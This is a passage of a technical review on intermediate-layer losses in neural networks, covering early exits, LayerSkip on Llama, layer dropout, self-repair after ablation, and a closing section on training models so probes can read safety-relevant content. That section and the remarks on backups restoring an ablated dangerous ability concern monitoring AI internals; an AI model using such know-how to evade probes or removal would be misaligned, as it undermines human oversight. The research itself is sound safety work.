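On CIFAR-100, joint training improved the full-budget result over the end-to-end baseline by 0.4 points for a ResNet-34, 2.5 for a tiny vision transformer (ViT-T) and 5.5 for Huang and colleagues' own design. This fits the older idea that inner losses curb overfitting, since CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and ImageNet has over a million. But that can't be the full explanation, because the ResNet that lost up to 7 percent was also trained on CIFAR-100. Kubaty and colleagues used a different optimizer and stronger data augmentation, and either could have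 affected the results.

### What the exits change inside

Kubaty and colleagues made four measurements to explain these results. The first was gradient dominance, or how well each exit's gradient aligns with the total gradient. The middle exits dominate under joint training, and the deepest ones dominate under mixed training. An exit's position affects its score, because an early exit has no gradient on the layers above it. But this effect is the same in both regimes, so position doesn't explain the shift towards the deep exits. The shift suggests that a backbone already trained for the final prediction continues to favor that prediction after the other exits are added.

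Mode connectivity tests whether two trained networks are versions of the same solution. Because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, the researchers first reorder one network's units to match the other's. They then blend the two sets of weights in varying proportions. If the loss stays low for every blend, the networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of good weight settings. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the disjoint and mixed networks shared a basin, but the joint network was in a different one.

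Mixed training starts from a backbone trained as in the disjoint regime, so it isn't surprising that the two end up in the same basin. The separate basin for joint training shows that it reached a different solution, though not necessarily a worse one. It would help to know whether two jointly trained networks share a basin.

The numerical rank of a layer is the number of independent directions that its states span across many images. In an ordinary network, early layers have a higher rank than deep ones. Adding exits raised the rank across the layers, by similar amounts in joint and mixed training. This is evidence against the idea that inner losses squeeze the states into a few directions. The higher rank also can't explain why joint training gives weaker final predictions, because mixed training raised the rank with little loss of accuracy.

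The fourth measure was the mutual information between the input image and each layer's state. With exits, early layers held more information about the input than they did in the backbone trained alone, and the last layers held less. Both effects were stronger in joint training. Kubaty and colleagues suggest that easy images need little compression before an early exit can classify them.

If early layers were discarding information that later layers need, we would expect them to hold less information, not more. But the measure counts all information about the image, relevant or not, and some of the estimates rise from one layer to the next, which true mutual information cannot do. The early features may also be slightly wrong rather than missing, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's account of contaminated features.

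### The order in which exits join training

Kubaty and colleagues also tried adding the exits one at a time. These are the full-budget accuracies of ViT-T on CIFAR-100.

| Order of training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Shallowest exit first, training only the part of the backbone that belongs to the current exit | 34.5 |
| Shallowest exit first, then deeper exits as well, with nothing frozen | 54.4 |
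| Output loss only, with exits fitted afterwards (disjoint) | 64.0 |
| All exits from the start (joint) | 66.5 |
| Output loss first, then all exits (mixed) | 70.3 |
| Output loss first, then exits from deepest to shallowest | 71.6 |

The method in the first row closely resembles local learning, and it did very badly. The second row is more surprising. All the weights were still trainable when the deeper exits were added, and the last stage used the same losses as joint training, yet accuracy was 12 points lower. Those runs varied a lot (a standard deviation of 4.8 points), but the gap is larger than that. Training the shallow exits first seems to harm the network in a way that later training doesn't fully repair.

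Adding exits from the deepest to the shallowest worked best here and for Huang and colleagues' design, but it isn't a general rule. BERT, a text model, scored 81.3 percent at sorting newsgroup posts with this order and 85.3 percent with mixed training.

Changing the loss weights had a smaller effect. In a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, giving deeper exits more weight raised joint training's full-budget accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered its quarter-budget accuracy by 1.7. Full-budget accuracy went from 0.7 points below the end-to-end baseline to 0.4 above it, although differences this small are within the variation between runs. In the mixed regime, the same weights added only 0.25 points at the full budget, probably because training the backbone first had already favored the deep exits.

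The number of exits also matters, but adding more doesn't consistently help or hurt. With an exit after every block, joint training of the ResNet-50 slightly trailed the baseline (65.6 against 65.8 percent). With an exit after every third block, it reached 67.2 percent, which also beat mixed training. With an exit after every fifth block, it matched the baseline at 65.8 percent.

Larger exit heads also gave inconsistent results. Under joint training, replacing one-layer heads with two-layer heads raised ViT-T's full-budget accuracy from 56.0 to 57.7 percent on Tiny ImageNet but lowered it from 82.5 to 81.0 percent on a smaller ten-class dataset.

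### The LayerSkip recipe for language models

Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) adapted early exits to Meta's Llama language models in *LayerSkip*. They first applied the output head to every layer of a 32-layer Llama while it completed a piece of code. A token needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect rule for stopping would have saved only about 26 percent of the computation, and they wanted the model to reach its answer sooner.

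After training, the model can use its early layers to draft several tokens and its remaining layers to check them all at once. This method, called self-speculative decoding, generated text up to 2.16 times as fast as ordinary generation. The full model's output determines each final token, so any damage to the last layer affects the text that users see.

One of the recipe's three parts is a shared output head. Every layer uses the model's own head, so the method adds no parameters, and the head learns to decode states from different depths.

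Another part is layer dropout, which skips layers at random during training. With the layers numbered from 0 to L − 1, the chance of skipping layer l is

pₘₐₓ × (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1).

With layer dropout, the first layer always runs, the middle layer is skipped about 4 percent of the time, and the last layer is skipped with probability pₘₐₓ, which was 10 percent in the main experiments. When the last layer is skipped, the output head receives the state beneath it, so the ordinary output loss trains that state directly. Layer dropout therefore works a little like occasionally applying a loss to an inner layer, mostly near the top of the network.

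The third part is a next-token loss at each depth, with weights that grow quickly towards the output. For a chosen scale s, the weight of layer l before normalization is

s × (0 + 1 + … + l)

for every layer except the last, and

(L − 1) + s × (0 + 1 + … + (L − 2))

for the last. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. With four layers and s = 0.2, this gives:

| Layer | Weight before normalization | Final weight |
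|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 3 + 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 3.6 | 0.82 |

The first layer gets no loss, and the last layer's loss gets most of the weight. This is sensible because the earliest layers give poor answers. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) describes weighting rules that helped the early layers of small decoders without harming the full model. But when a larger model, T5-large, stopped after only a few layers, its summaries were much worse, and so long that they took more time to produce than the full model's.

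The four-layer example understates how much the recipe would reduce the last layer's weight in a deep model. In a 32-layer model with the same scale and every exit active, that weight would be 0.11, because 30 inner losses take up the rest.

Elhoushi and colleagues found that using every exit at every step slowed training and lowered the last layer's accuracy. Training slows because the output head scores the whole vocabulary at each exit. They therefore activate the exits according to one of two schedules. The rotating schedule activates every Rth exit and shifts the selection at each step. With R = 8, a 32-layer model uses four exits at a time. On a step that uses the exits after layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 (counting from 1), the last layer's weight rises from 0.11 to 0.59. The gradual schedule starts from the last layer and adds one exit at a time until all are active halfway through training.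 It resembles the deepest-first order that worked best for ViT-T.

### What happened to the last layer of Llama

The main experiments used this recipe to further train finished Llama models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, scored in percent. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Test | Last layer, original | Last layer, LayerSkip | Middle layer, original | Middle layer, LayerSkip |
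|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia perplexity | 4.32 | 4.30 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 46.0 | 43.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | Wikipedia perplexity | 3.97 | 3.98 | 507 | 10.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 55.2 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wikipedia perplexity | 5.63 | 5.38 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 66.5 | 60.5 | 27.6 | 38.1 |

Perplexity improved enormously in the middle layers. In the last layers, it stayed the same or improved, but MMLU scores fell. Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell from 54.2 to 45.0 percent, while many of its common-sense scores hardly changed. Perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which don't test knowledge or reasoning, so it may not reflect these declines.

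It isn't clear that the inner losses caused the damage. The comparison is between the original models and LayerSkip versions trained on another 52 billion tokens (419 billion for Llama 3 8B) of a different mixture of text and code, with layer dropout as well as exit losses. A change of data alone can lower some scores and raise others. The comparison lacks a control model given the same additional training with only the output loss.

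Two other LayerSkip experiments have better baselines. The first trained models from scratch on 26 billion tokens, with and without the recipe. The last layer did slightly worse on some tasks and better on others, though the runs with dropout also used higher learning rates. The second fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn requests into a structured format. The recipe lowered the full model's exact matches from 85.9 to 82.9 percent and raised the middle layer's from zero to over 75 percent. This run used a loss scale of 1 rather than 0.2 and twice as much dropout as the main experiments, so the three-point drop reflects a strong version of the whole recipe.

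Elhoushi and colleagues have a different explanation for Llama 3's larger losses. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on increasing amounts of text, the last layer's perplexity fell, but the middle layer's rose sharply unless they used exit losses. Longer end-to-end training seems to move the middle layers' states further from the format the output head uses. Llama 3 had trained on several times as many tokens as Llama 2, so its middle layers had to change more to match that format.

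The LayerSkip results suggest adding exit losses early, whereas Kubaty and colleagues' results favour adding them late. These results may be compatible, because a late start may be harmless only if enough training follows. Kubaty and colleagues trained until no exit improved any further, while the LayerSkip runs used a fixed number of tokens that was small compared with the original training.

Later work on these checkpoints can understate the decline in final-layer performance. Xie, Li and Kang (2026) report in *FlexEE* that exit losses greatly improved the middle layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and left the final layer "nearly unchanged", as measured by perplexity and entropy on Wikipedia text. Their early-exit system scores 59.9 percent on MMLU using an average of 22 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, against 60.0 for the full LayerSkip version of the model. The original Llama 3 scored 66.5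 in the earlier tests, so most of the drop had occurred before any early exiting.

### Layer dropout without exit losses

LayerSkip combines dropout with exit losses, so either could have weakened the last layer. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) studied dropout alone in more than 2,400 training runs. The table shows how dropout changed the final validation loss of a 906-million-parameter language model, compared with no dropout. Dropout rises with depth in all three schedules, and within a column they all skip the same total amount of computation.

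| Dropout over the course of training | 5% of computation saved | 20% of computation saved |
|---|---|---|
| Starts high and falls to zero | −0.06% | +1.55% |
| Constant | +0.42% | +2.34% |
| Starts at zero and rises | +1.34% | +7.04% |

LayerSkip used the rising schedule when training from scratch, so poor timing of the dropout may account for some of the last-layer losses in those runs. Timing can't explain the results in the Llama table, where dropout was constant. Constant dropout at a similar average rate raised the loss by less than half a percent here, so dropout probably didn't cause a six-point fall on MMLU, though a small change in loss doesn't reliably predict the change in benchmark scores.

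Dropout also improved the early exits even when no loss was attached to them. Without dropout, the loss jumped when the model stopped even one layer early, whereas with dropout it stayed steady over the last several layers. The falling schedule did about as well as the constant one, so the benefit outlasted the dropout. When Elhoushi and colleagues froze these models and trained additional layers as exits, the models trained with dropout kept their advantage.

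Dropout did least harm when it was applied early in training and then removed, while Kubaty and colleagues found that exit losses did least harm when they were added late. One possible reason is that dropout adds noise, which a final stretch of normal training can clean up, whereas an exit loss determines which features the early layers learn. Lee and colleagues' 2014 method faded out its inner losses during training, but comparing fading and late exit losses in a modern language model would be more useful.

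### How much of the cost comes from the losses themselves

On ImageNet, timing appears to account for almost all of the accuracy lost in joint training. Mixed training, which trains the backbone first, recovered 1.89 of the 1.94 points lost by ViT-S and 2.81 of the 3.22 lost by ViT-T. However, the baseline may be too low, because mixed training has two phases and the end-to-end backbone has only one. On Tiny ImageNet, mixed training took an average of 1,166 passes through the data, compared with 523 for disjoint training, including those used to fit the exits. If another phase of training without exits would have improved the backbone, the exits reduce accuracy by more than these figures suggest.

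Accuracy also stayed lower with exits when Kubaty and colleagues fine-tuned a larger vision transformer, already trained on ImageNet, to classify CIFAR-100. At the full budget, end-to-end fine-tuning reached 89.95 percent, mixed training 88.23 and joint training 87.85. Starting the exits late, as mixed training does, therefore recovered less than a fifth of the drop seen with joint training. The exits' training losses probably explain the rest, since the backbone was already strong before the exits were added.

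In other networks, early exits cause almost no loss of final accuracy. *Adaptive AI* (2026) trained a four-exit version of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on a hundred ImageNet classes. Training the exits in parallel with the backbone gave a final accuracy of 80.3 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for sequential training, and made all the earlier exits more accurate.

Some of the cost may come from grading every exit on every example. An early layer then has to work on hard cases that it could leave to the layers above. Lorenc, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *N-vium*, remove this requirement. Their language model has several exits, and a small router at each one decides how much that exit contributes for the current token. If exit k gives the correct token a probability πₖ and has a share pₖ of the prediction, training minimizes

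−log(p₁π₁ + p₂π₂ + … + pₙπₙ),

plus a small penalty for using deep exits.

Suppose an early exit gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and the last exit gives it 0.8. With separate losses of equal weight, the early exit's loss would be −ln 0.1 = 2.3, against 0.22 for the last. If the router instead gives the early exit a share of 0.05, the combined probability is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.765, and the loss is 0.27. The early exit's gradient is then scaled by its fraction of the combined probability, 0.005/0.765, or less than 1 percent. On an easy token, where the router gives the early exit most of the share, the scaling can be close to 1. The loss weight therefore adjusts to each token, whereas LayerSkip fixes it by depth.

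Lorenc and colleagues trained early-exit models from scratch and compared them with ordinary transformers that had the same number of parameters and were trained on the same data. A 24-layer model with four exits had a perplexity of 18.21, compared with 18.9 for the ordinary transformer, and generated text about 27 percent faster. Their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was 57.9 percent faster with no increase in perplexity.

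Those figures are for the combined prediction, which had a much lower perplexity than any single exit, including the last. The early exits may have weakened the final layers, but we would also expect the last exit to do worse alone if the final layers had specialized in the tokens that the router leaves to them.

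## Whether redundancy falls or takes another form

Kerce expects inner losses to leave a network with fewer backups. The nearly identical block losses in Moon and colleagues' experiments suggest that inner losses leave more layers idle. Both could be true of the same network, so researchers have to measure backups and idle layers separately, and measurements of backups are easy to misread.

### What later layers do after an ablation

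McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. Both use logits, the scores that the output head gives to tokens before they are converted into probabilities. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top token. They measured its total effect by replacing that output with the layer's output on another prompt, letting the later layers react, and recording how much the logit changed.

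For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers that rely on it. Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Later layers compensated for ablations in two ways. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention module in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) also normally lower the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less when the attention module promoting that token was ablated. By layer 23, these MLPs produced almost all of the response to an ablation.

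Earlier researchers suspected that networks learn to repair themselves because of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still repairs itself, so dropout isn't necessary. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break a component by accident and so favor robustness, but they call this a conjecture. Because the cause of self-repair is unknown, it is hard to predict whether per-layer losses would remove it.

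Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

When many of the heads in later layers were removed, the components after them partly compensated, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes these components overcorrected, and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that this self-repair probably has no single explanation.

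One mechanism Rushing and Nanda found is the final normalization, which can partly offset a head's removal without any other component replacing it. Removing a head whose output agrees with the rest of the state makes the state smaller, so the normalization scales up what remains. By a rough estimate, this offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. It also happens in the last layer, where setting one head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been increasing it. Kerce also zeroed last-layer heads, so normalization could account for some of the small effects in the control model.

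Another part of the repair came from small sets of neurons that had been counteracting the head's effect. On over 40 percent of the tokens examined in Llama 7B, the most active of these neurons offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt, so researchers can't rely on one fixed list of a model's backups.

### What a drop of 0.6 logits can mean

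Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits to the correct token, which multiplies the token's odds by about seven. Ablating the head removes that contribution, but later components restore 1.4 logits, so the token's logit drops by only 0.6. By the formula above, self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. Ablating a head that adds 0.6 logits and has no backup would cause the same drop.

The restored 1.4 can also come from either of two arrangements. A dormant backup adds nothing while the head is working and adds 1.4 when the head is gone. A counterweight subtracts 1.4 in response to the head's signal and stops when the signal disappears. The table shows how further measurements distinguish the two. Freezing a component means holding its output at what it was in the intact network.

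| Situation | Head's direct effect | Drop when the head is ablated | Drop with later components frozen | Drop when its partner is ablated too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head with a dormant backup | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Head with a counterweight | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Minor head | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | no partner |
| Clean module | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | no partner |
| Minor head in a fragile network | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | no partner |

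Removing a head to delete a dangerous ability leaves most of the ability intact if the head has a backup. When the head has a counterweight instead, the two together added only 0.6 logits, and removing the head eliminates that entire contribution.

A drop of 2.0 is also ambiguous. It could come from removing a clean module that does something no other component can, or from removing a minor head in a way that disrupts the later layers. Rushing and Nanda call this disruption downstream breakage. A large total effect with a small direct effect doesn't always indicate fragility. The early layers of Chinchilla had this pattern, as we would expect if later layers build on their output. A researcher can test for fragility by replacing the head's output with a realistic one instead of zeros, and by checking whether the ablation also worsens predictions on unrelated text.

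Kerce's ablation ratios compare only the second column of numbers in the table, so they can't tell these situations apart.

### Finding a backup that does nothing

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. Three attention heads contribute much of its preference for Mary over John. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and this preference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, as expected if the eight are backups rather than counterweights.

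Gong and colleagues proved that, in the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and individual ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Their method therefore ablates each candidate with and without the three main heads present, and ranks candidates by how much larger the effect is when those heads are absent. It recovered the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

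They then removed the three main heads and froze the eight highest-ranked candidates. Mary's lead fell by another 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads, so the candidates were responsible for the repair. Holding the normalization fixed made the method more accurate, so it was not just detecting rescaling. The results were much weaker elsewhere. In twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

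### Whether anything switches on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that units which seem to start compensating for an ablated component have actually stopped counteracting it. They tested four language models on judging whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons using a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the signal had its normal value, at 0 it favoured neither verdict, and at −1 it had the value for the opposite verdict. They measured how much later units, such as single neurons, contributed to the verdict at each dose.

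A unit that switches on only when the signal is lost should stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found approximately straight lines instead:

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the unit contributes at a dose of zero and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9 percent of the unit's range. A gentle curve might have predicted them just as well. The evidence also comes from a single task, and from units chosen because their outputs relate to truth or falsehood.

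This account is closer to Gong and colleagues' than it first appears. If removing the three main heads in GPT-2 corresponds to a dose of zero, the backups' rise from 0.57 to 1.68 fits the formula with own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11. Two points always fit a line, so this doesn't test the formula, but it shows that a component can have a negative slope and still help in the intact network. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in the GPT-2 task, and seven fitted the law, all with negative slopes. The heads may therefore respond gradually, without a switch, and still preserve the behaviour when the main heads are removed.

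Layers also oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two additions are equally long, this makes their sum about 11 percent shorter than if they were orthogonal. The opposition developed during training. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed the output, some of the next layers added part of it back.

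This suggests that much of what looks like a response to damage is part of a model's normal operation. It can't fully explain self-repair, though, because GPT-2 small has well-documented backups even though GPT-2 was one of the families without the pattern.

Inner losses can penalize a counterweight, though not a perfectly dormant backup. Suppose a head in layer 2 adds 2.0 logits, a counterweight in layer 5 subtracts 1.4, and the right amount is 0.6. The output loss depends only on the total, which is correct. A next-token loss after layer 2 is computed before the subtraction, when the prediction is too confident, so it trains the head to add less. Inner losses could therefore reduce counterweights in later layers. The loss after layer 2 would not reduce a counterweight in that layer's own perceptron, because it is computed after the perceptron has made its correction.

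Per-layer losses may also create more backups. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components work by improving a running guess at the next token, so a later component makes a correction if earlier ones have not already made it. They offer this as a speculative explanation of self-repair and cite evidence for and against it. But a next-token loss at every depth explicitly trains layers to improve this guess. If the explanation is right, Kerce's losses could reduce counterweights while adding backups, and ablating one head at a time might not reveal the change.

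### Whether newer models have fewer idle layers

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured layer redundancy by asking how well a model would tolerate stopping early. For an exit after layer l in a model with L layers, they compute

sᵅ × ((L − l)/L)¹⁻ᵅ,

where s is the similarity between the logits at the exit and the final logits, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α sets the balance between similarity and savings. The second factor is the share of layers skipped. With α = ½, stopping halfway with a similarity of 0.8 scores √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. A model's overall score is the average over all possible exits.

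The scale is narrower than it looks. With α = ½, a 32-layer model whose every layer produced the final logits would score about 0.67. If its inner logits were unrelated to the final ones (a cosine similarity of zero), it would still score about 0.47.

Wei and colleagues also ran the models with exits chosen by comparing each layer's logits with the final ones, which a real system could not do without first running every layer. The table shows the share of layers skipped this way with accuracy falling by no more than about five points.

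| Model | Score | Layers skipped on MMLU (%) | Layers skipped on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 4.69 | 2.13 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26 | 4.48 |

The paper concludes that newer models have less layer redundancy. Of the later models scored without early-exit tuning, all but GPT-OSS-20B did fall below Llama2-7B. But the trend depends heavily on using Llama2-7B as the baseline. Scores in the Qwen family rose from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.51 over three generations, and GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, has the highest score of all. The score is also a poor guide to how many layers a model could skip. Qwen3-8B scores almost the same as Llama2-7B but could skip far fewer.

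These savings are also not an upper limit, because the rule exits only when the whole list of logits is similar enough, and a model can choose the right token before that. Elhoushi and colleagues estimated much higher savings, 26 percent, for a perfect stopping rule.

The evidence of a decline is better within a single training run. Wei and colleagues compared checkpoints of Pythia-12B, an openly documented language model, and found that the logits in its middle layers became less like the final ones as training went on. Elhoushi and colleagues found something similar in their own models. Part of this may be a change of format, since the comparison applies the output head directly to inner states, but format doesn't explain all of it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens, which corrects for format, on Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. When the first layer's top prediction was one of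 the ten most frequent tokens, it had changed by the final layer about 80 percent of the time, and predictions of rarer tokens almost always changed. Function words and punctuation settled in earlier layers than nouns and verbs, so a layer can be necessary for some tokens but not others.

Models tuned for early exit tend to score higher. The LayerSkip version of Llama3-8B scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the original. EE-LLM-7B, another early-exit model, scored 0.56, while the SpecEE version of Llama2-7B scored 0.52, the same as the original. LayerSkip trains inner layers to predict the next token, so we should expect a higher score. In this sense, such losses increase layer redundancy by design. The score doesn't show whether they also change how many backups the model has.

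### A loss that spreads the work across layers

An inner loss can also be designed to reduce layer redundancy. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, noticed that in many language models the middle layers barely change the direction of the hidden state, while the last layer changes it sharply. They suspected that the last layer was making up for underused middle layers.

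They measure how far layer l turns the state by its displacement,

dₗ = ½(1 − cosine similarity of the states before and after layer l),

which is 0 when the direction does not change. During training, they add a weighted sum of the displacements to the ordinary next-token loss. The weights grow exponentially with depth. In their main setting, about 63 percent of the weight falls on the last layer, 23 percent on the one before it and 9 percent on the one before that. This loss has no labels and no auxiliary head, so it tells a layer how little to change the state without telling it what to compute. Penalizing only the last layer didn't work, because the jump moved to the layer before it.

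The penalty eliminated the jump. In a 30-layer model with 3.4 billion parameters, the last layer's displacement fell from 0.0758 to 0.0018, or from a turn of about 32 degrees to one of about 5. The model's average score on nine benchmarks rose from 60.2 to 60.8 percent. In the same setting, the average rose by 1.0 points for a model with 170 million parameters and by 0.4 points for one with 1 billion.

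Displacement rose slightly in most of the middle layers and fell sharply in the last few. It rose from 0.0362 to 0.0397 in layer 14 and from 0.0205 to 0.0213 in layer 22. Shibata and colleagues say it rose in all of the first 26 layers except layer 8, but their figures also show a fall in layer 16, from 0.0396 to 0.0374.

By Shibata and colleagues' measure, some of the redundancy moved from the middle of the network to the end. The last layer, which had turned the state most, now barely turned it. However, a small turn so close to the output can still change the prediction, and a network can also lower its displacement just by letting the state grow, as happened in Sharma and Vu's looped models. Skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much performance drops would test redundancy more directly.

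Shibata and colleagues found that the inner layers of a LayerSkip model give better predictions than those of an ordinary model, but its last layer still rotates the hidden state far more than its middle layers do. A model can therefore look more redundant when researchers compare its predictions across depths, even if its last layer still changes the hidden state a great deal.

### Fewer backups and more idle layers at once

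A network can have fewer backups and more idle layers. In a six-layer network, for example, the first layer might compute the answer and the other five merely copy it. Ablating the first layer would destroy the answer, so that layer has no backup, even though the other five are idle. Another network could have many backups and no idle layers if every layer did substantial work and could also compensate for the loss of the one before it.

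A layer can also be both idle and a backup. Suppose the fifth layer of the six-layer network copies the answer if its input already contains it, and otherwise computes the answer itself. An engineer who skips that layer sees no damage and might reasonably conclude that it does nothing. But if someone later deletes the first layer to remove a dangerous ability, the fifth restores that ability. The scores that Wei and colleagues and Shibata and colleagues use come from intact networks, so they can't distinguish this layer from one that is useless in every situation.

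Next-token losses at inner layers could produce later layers that compensate when an earlier one fails. These losses reward early answers, which leaves later layers with less to do on easy tokens and may give them the capacity to compensate. LayerSkip's layer dropout directly encourages this by training the model to predict well with layers missing. The Chinchilla results show that self-repair can develop without dropout, but they don't rule out an effect of dropout.

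Kerce's experiment comes closest to measuring both kinds of redundancy in one pair of networks. With inner losses, predictions settled earlier, which suggests more idle layers, though the logit lens can't establish that the layers are idle. Ablations also had larger effects, which suggests fewer backups, but ablating heads without also ablating their possible backups can't establish this. Moon et al. compared the losses of successive blocks but didn't test for backups. Gong et al. and Ahmad et al. tested for compensation, but not in pairs of models that differ only in their inner losses.

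Gong and colleagues' method needs no retraining, so researchers could apply it to both the original Llama3-8B and its LayerSkip version. The LayerSkip version has a higher early-exit score. If it also had more backups, both kinds of redundancy would have risen. Researchers still couldn't separate the effect of the inner losses from that of layer dropout or the extra training data.

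## Whether safety-relevant content can be kept readable by training

Engineers added most of the inner losses described so far to make networks train better or run faster, and readable inner states were at most a side effect. A safety researcher might instead choose specific information, such as whether a request is harmful, and train the model so that probes can always read it. Dingeto tried this by training a small language model to keep chosen facts readable. Another group used probes for harmfulness and dishonesty to change how models behave, then checked whether new probes could still detect those properties.

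### Training the model instead of its reader

Dingeto's method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), grew out of a problem with tools that describe a network's inner states in words. In these tools, one network, the verbalizer, writes a description of a state, and a second network tries to rebuild the state from the description. Users tend to take an accurate reconstruction as a sign that the description is true.

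Dingeto tested a published pair of these networks for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time in a description. The reconstructions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2 percent of the claims noticeably affected them. The test misses some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher. Still, linear probes also recovered few specific facts from these states, which suggests that a better verbalizer would not have found much more, so RECAP changes the model being read instead.

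Training minimizes

J = L + w × ℓ(h, y),

where L is the next-token loss, h is the state at one chosen layer, and y is a set of facts about the text. In the main experiment, the model was Pythia-160M and the heads read layer 6. One set of linear heads predicted whether each of K chosen words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. Another head predicted which of those words, if any, stood eight positions back. A program can compute both answers from the text, so nobody has to label anything. There is no stop-gradient, so the heads' loss also trains layer 6 and everything below it.

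The heads may have co-adapted with the model, so only fresh probes count as evidence. After training, Dingeto sets the heads aside, fits new linear probes to the model's states, and tests them on separate text.

A probe's AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen passage containing a given word higher than a randomly chosen passage without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The table compares RECAP models with a control that continued its pretraining on the same 500 million tokens without the heads.

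| Loss for the word heads | Chosen words | w | AUC of fresh probes | Increase in next-token loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | 0.77–0.80 | – |
| Unbalanced | 8 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| Unbalanced | 64 | 1.0 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.064 |
| Balanced | 64 | 0.1 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
| Balanced | 512 | 1.0 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

For 64 words, the balanced version made the content almost perfectly readable and raised the loss by 0.010 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.015 to 0.034, so the true increase could be zero. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by 13 to 18 percent.

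The model's loss may have increased so much with 512 words partly because that run gave the heads' loss ten times as much weight, 1.0 instead of 0.1. At a weight of 1.0, going from 8 words to 64 only changed the increase from 0.047 to 0.064 nats. The result for 512 words therefore doesn't establish that the state, which has only 768 dimensions, was running out of room. A 512-word run at 0.1 would show how much of the increase came from the weight.

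### The head that always answered "absent"

The balanced loss was introduced to fix a failure. With 512 words and an ordinary, unbalanced loss, the heads reached a low training loss, but new probes showed that nothing had become readable.

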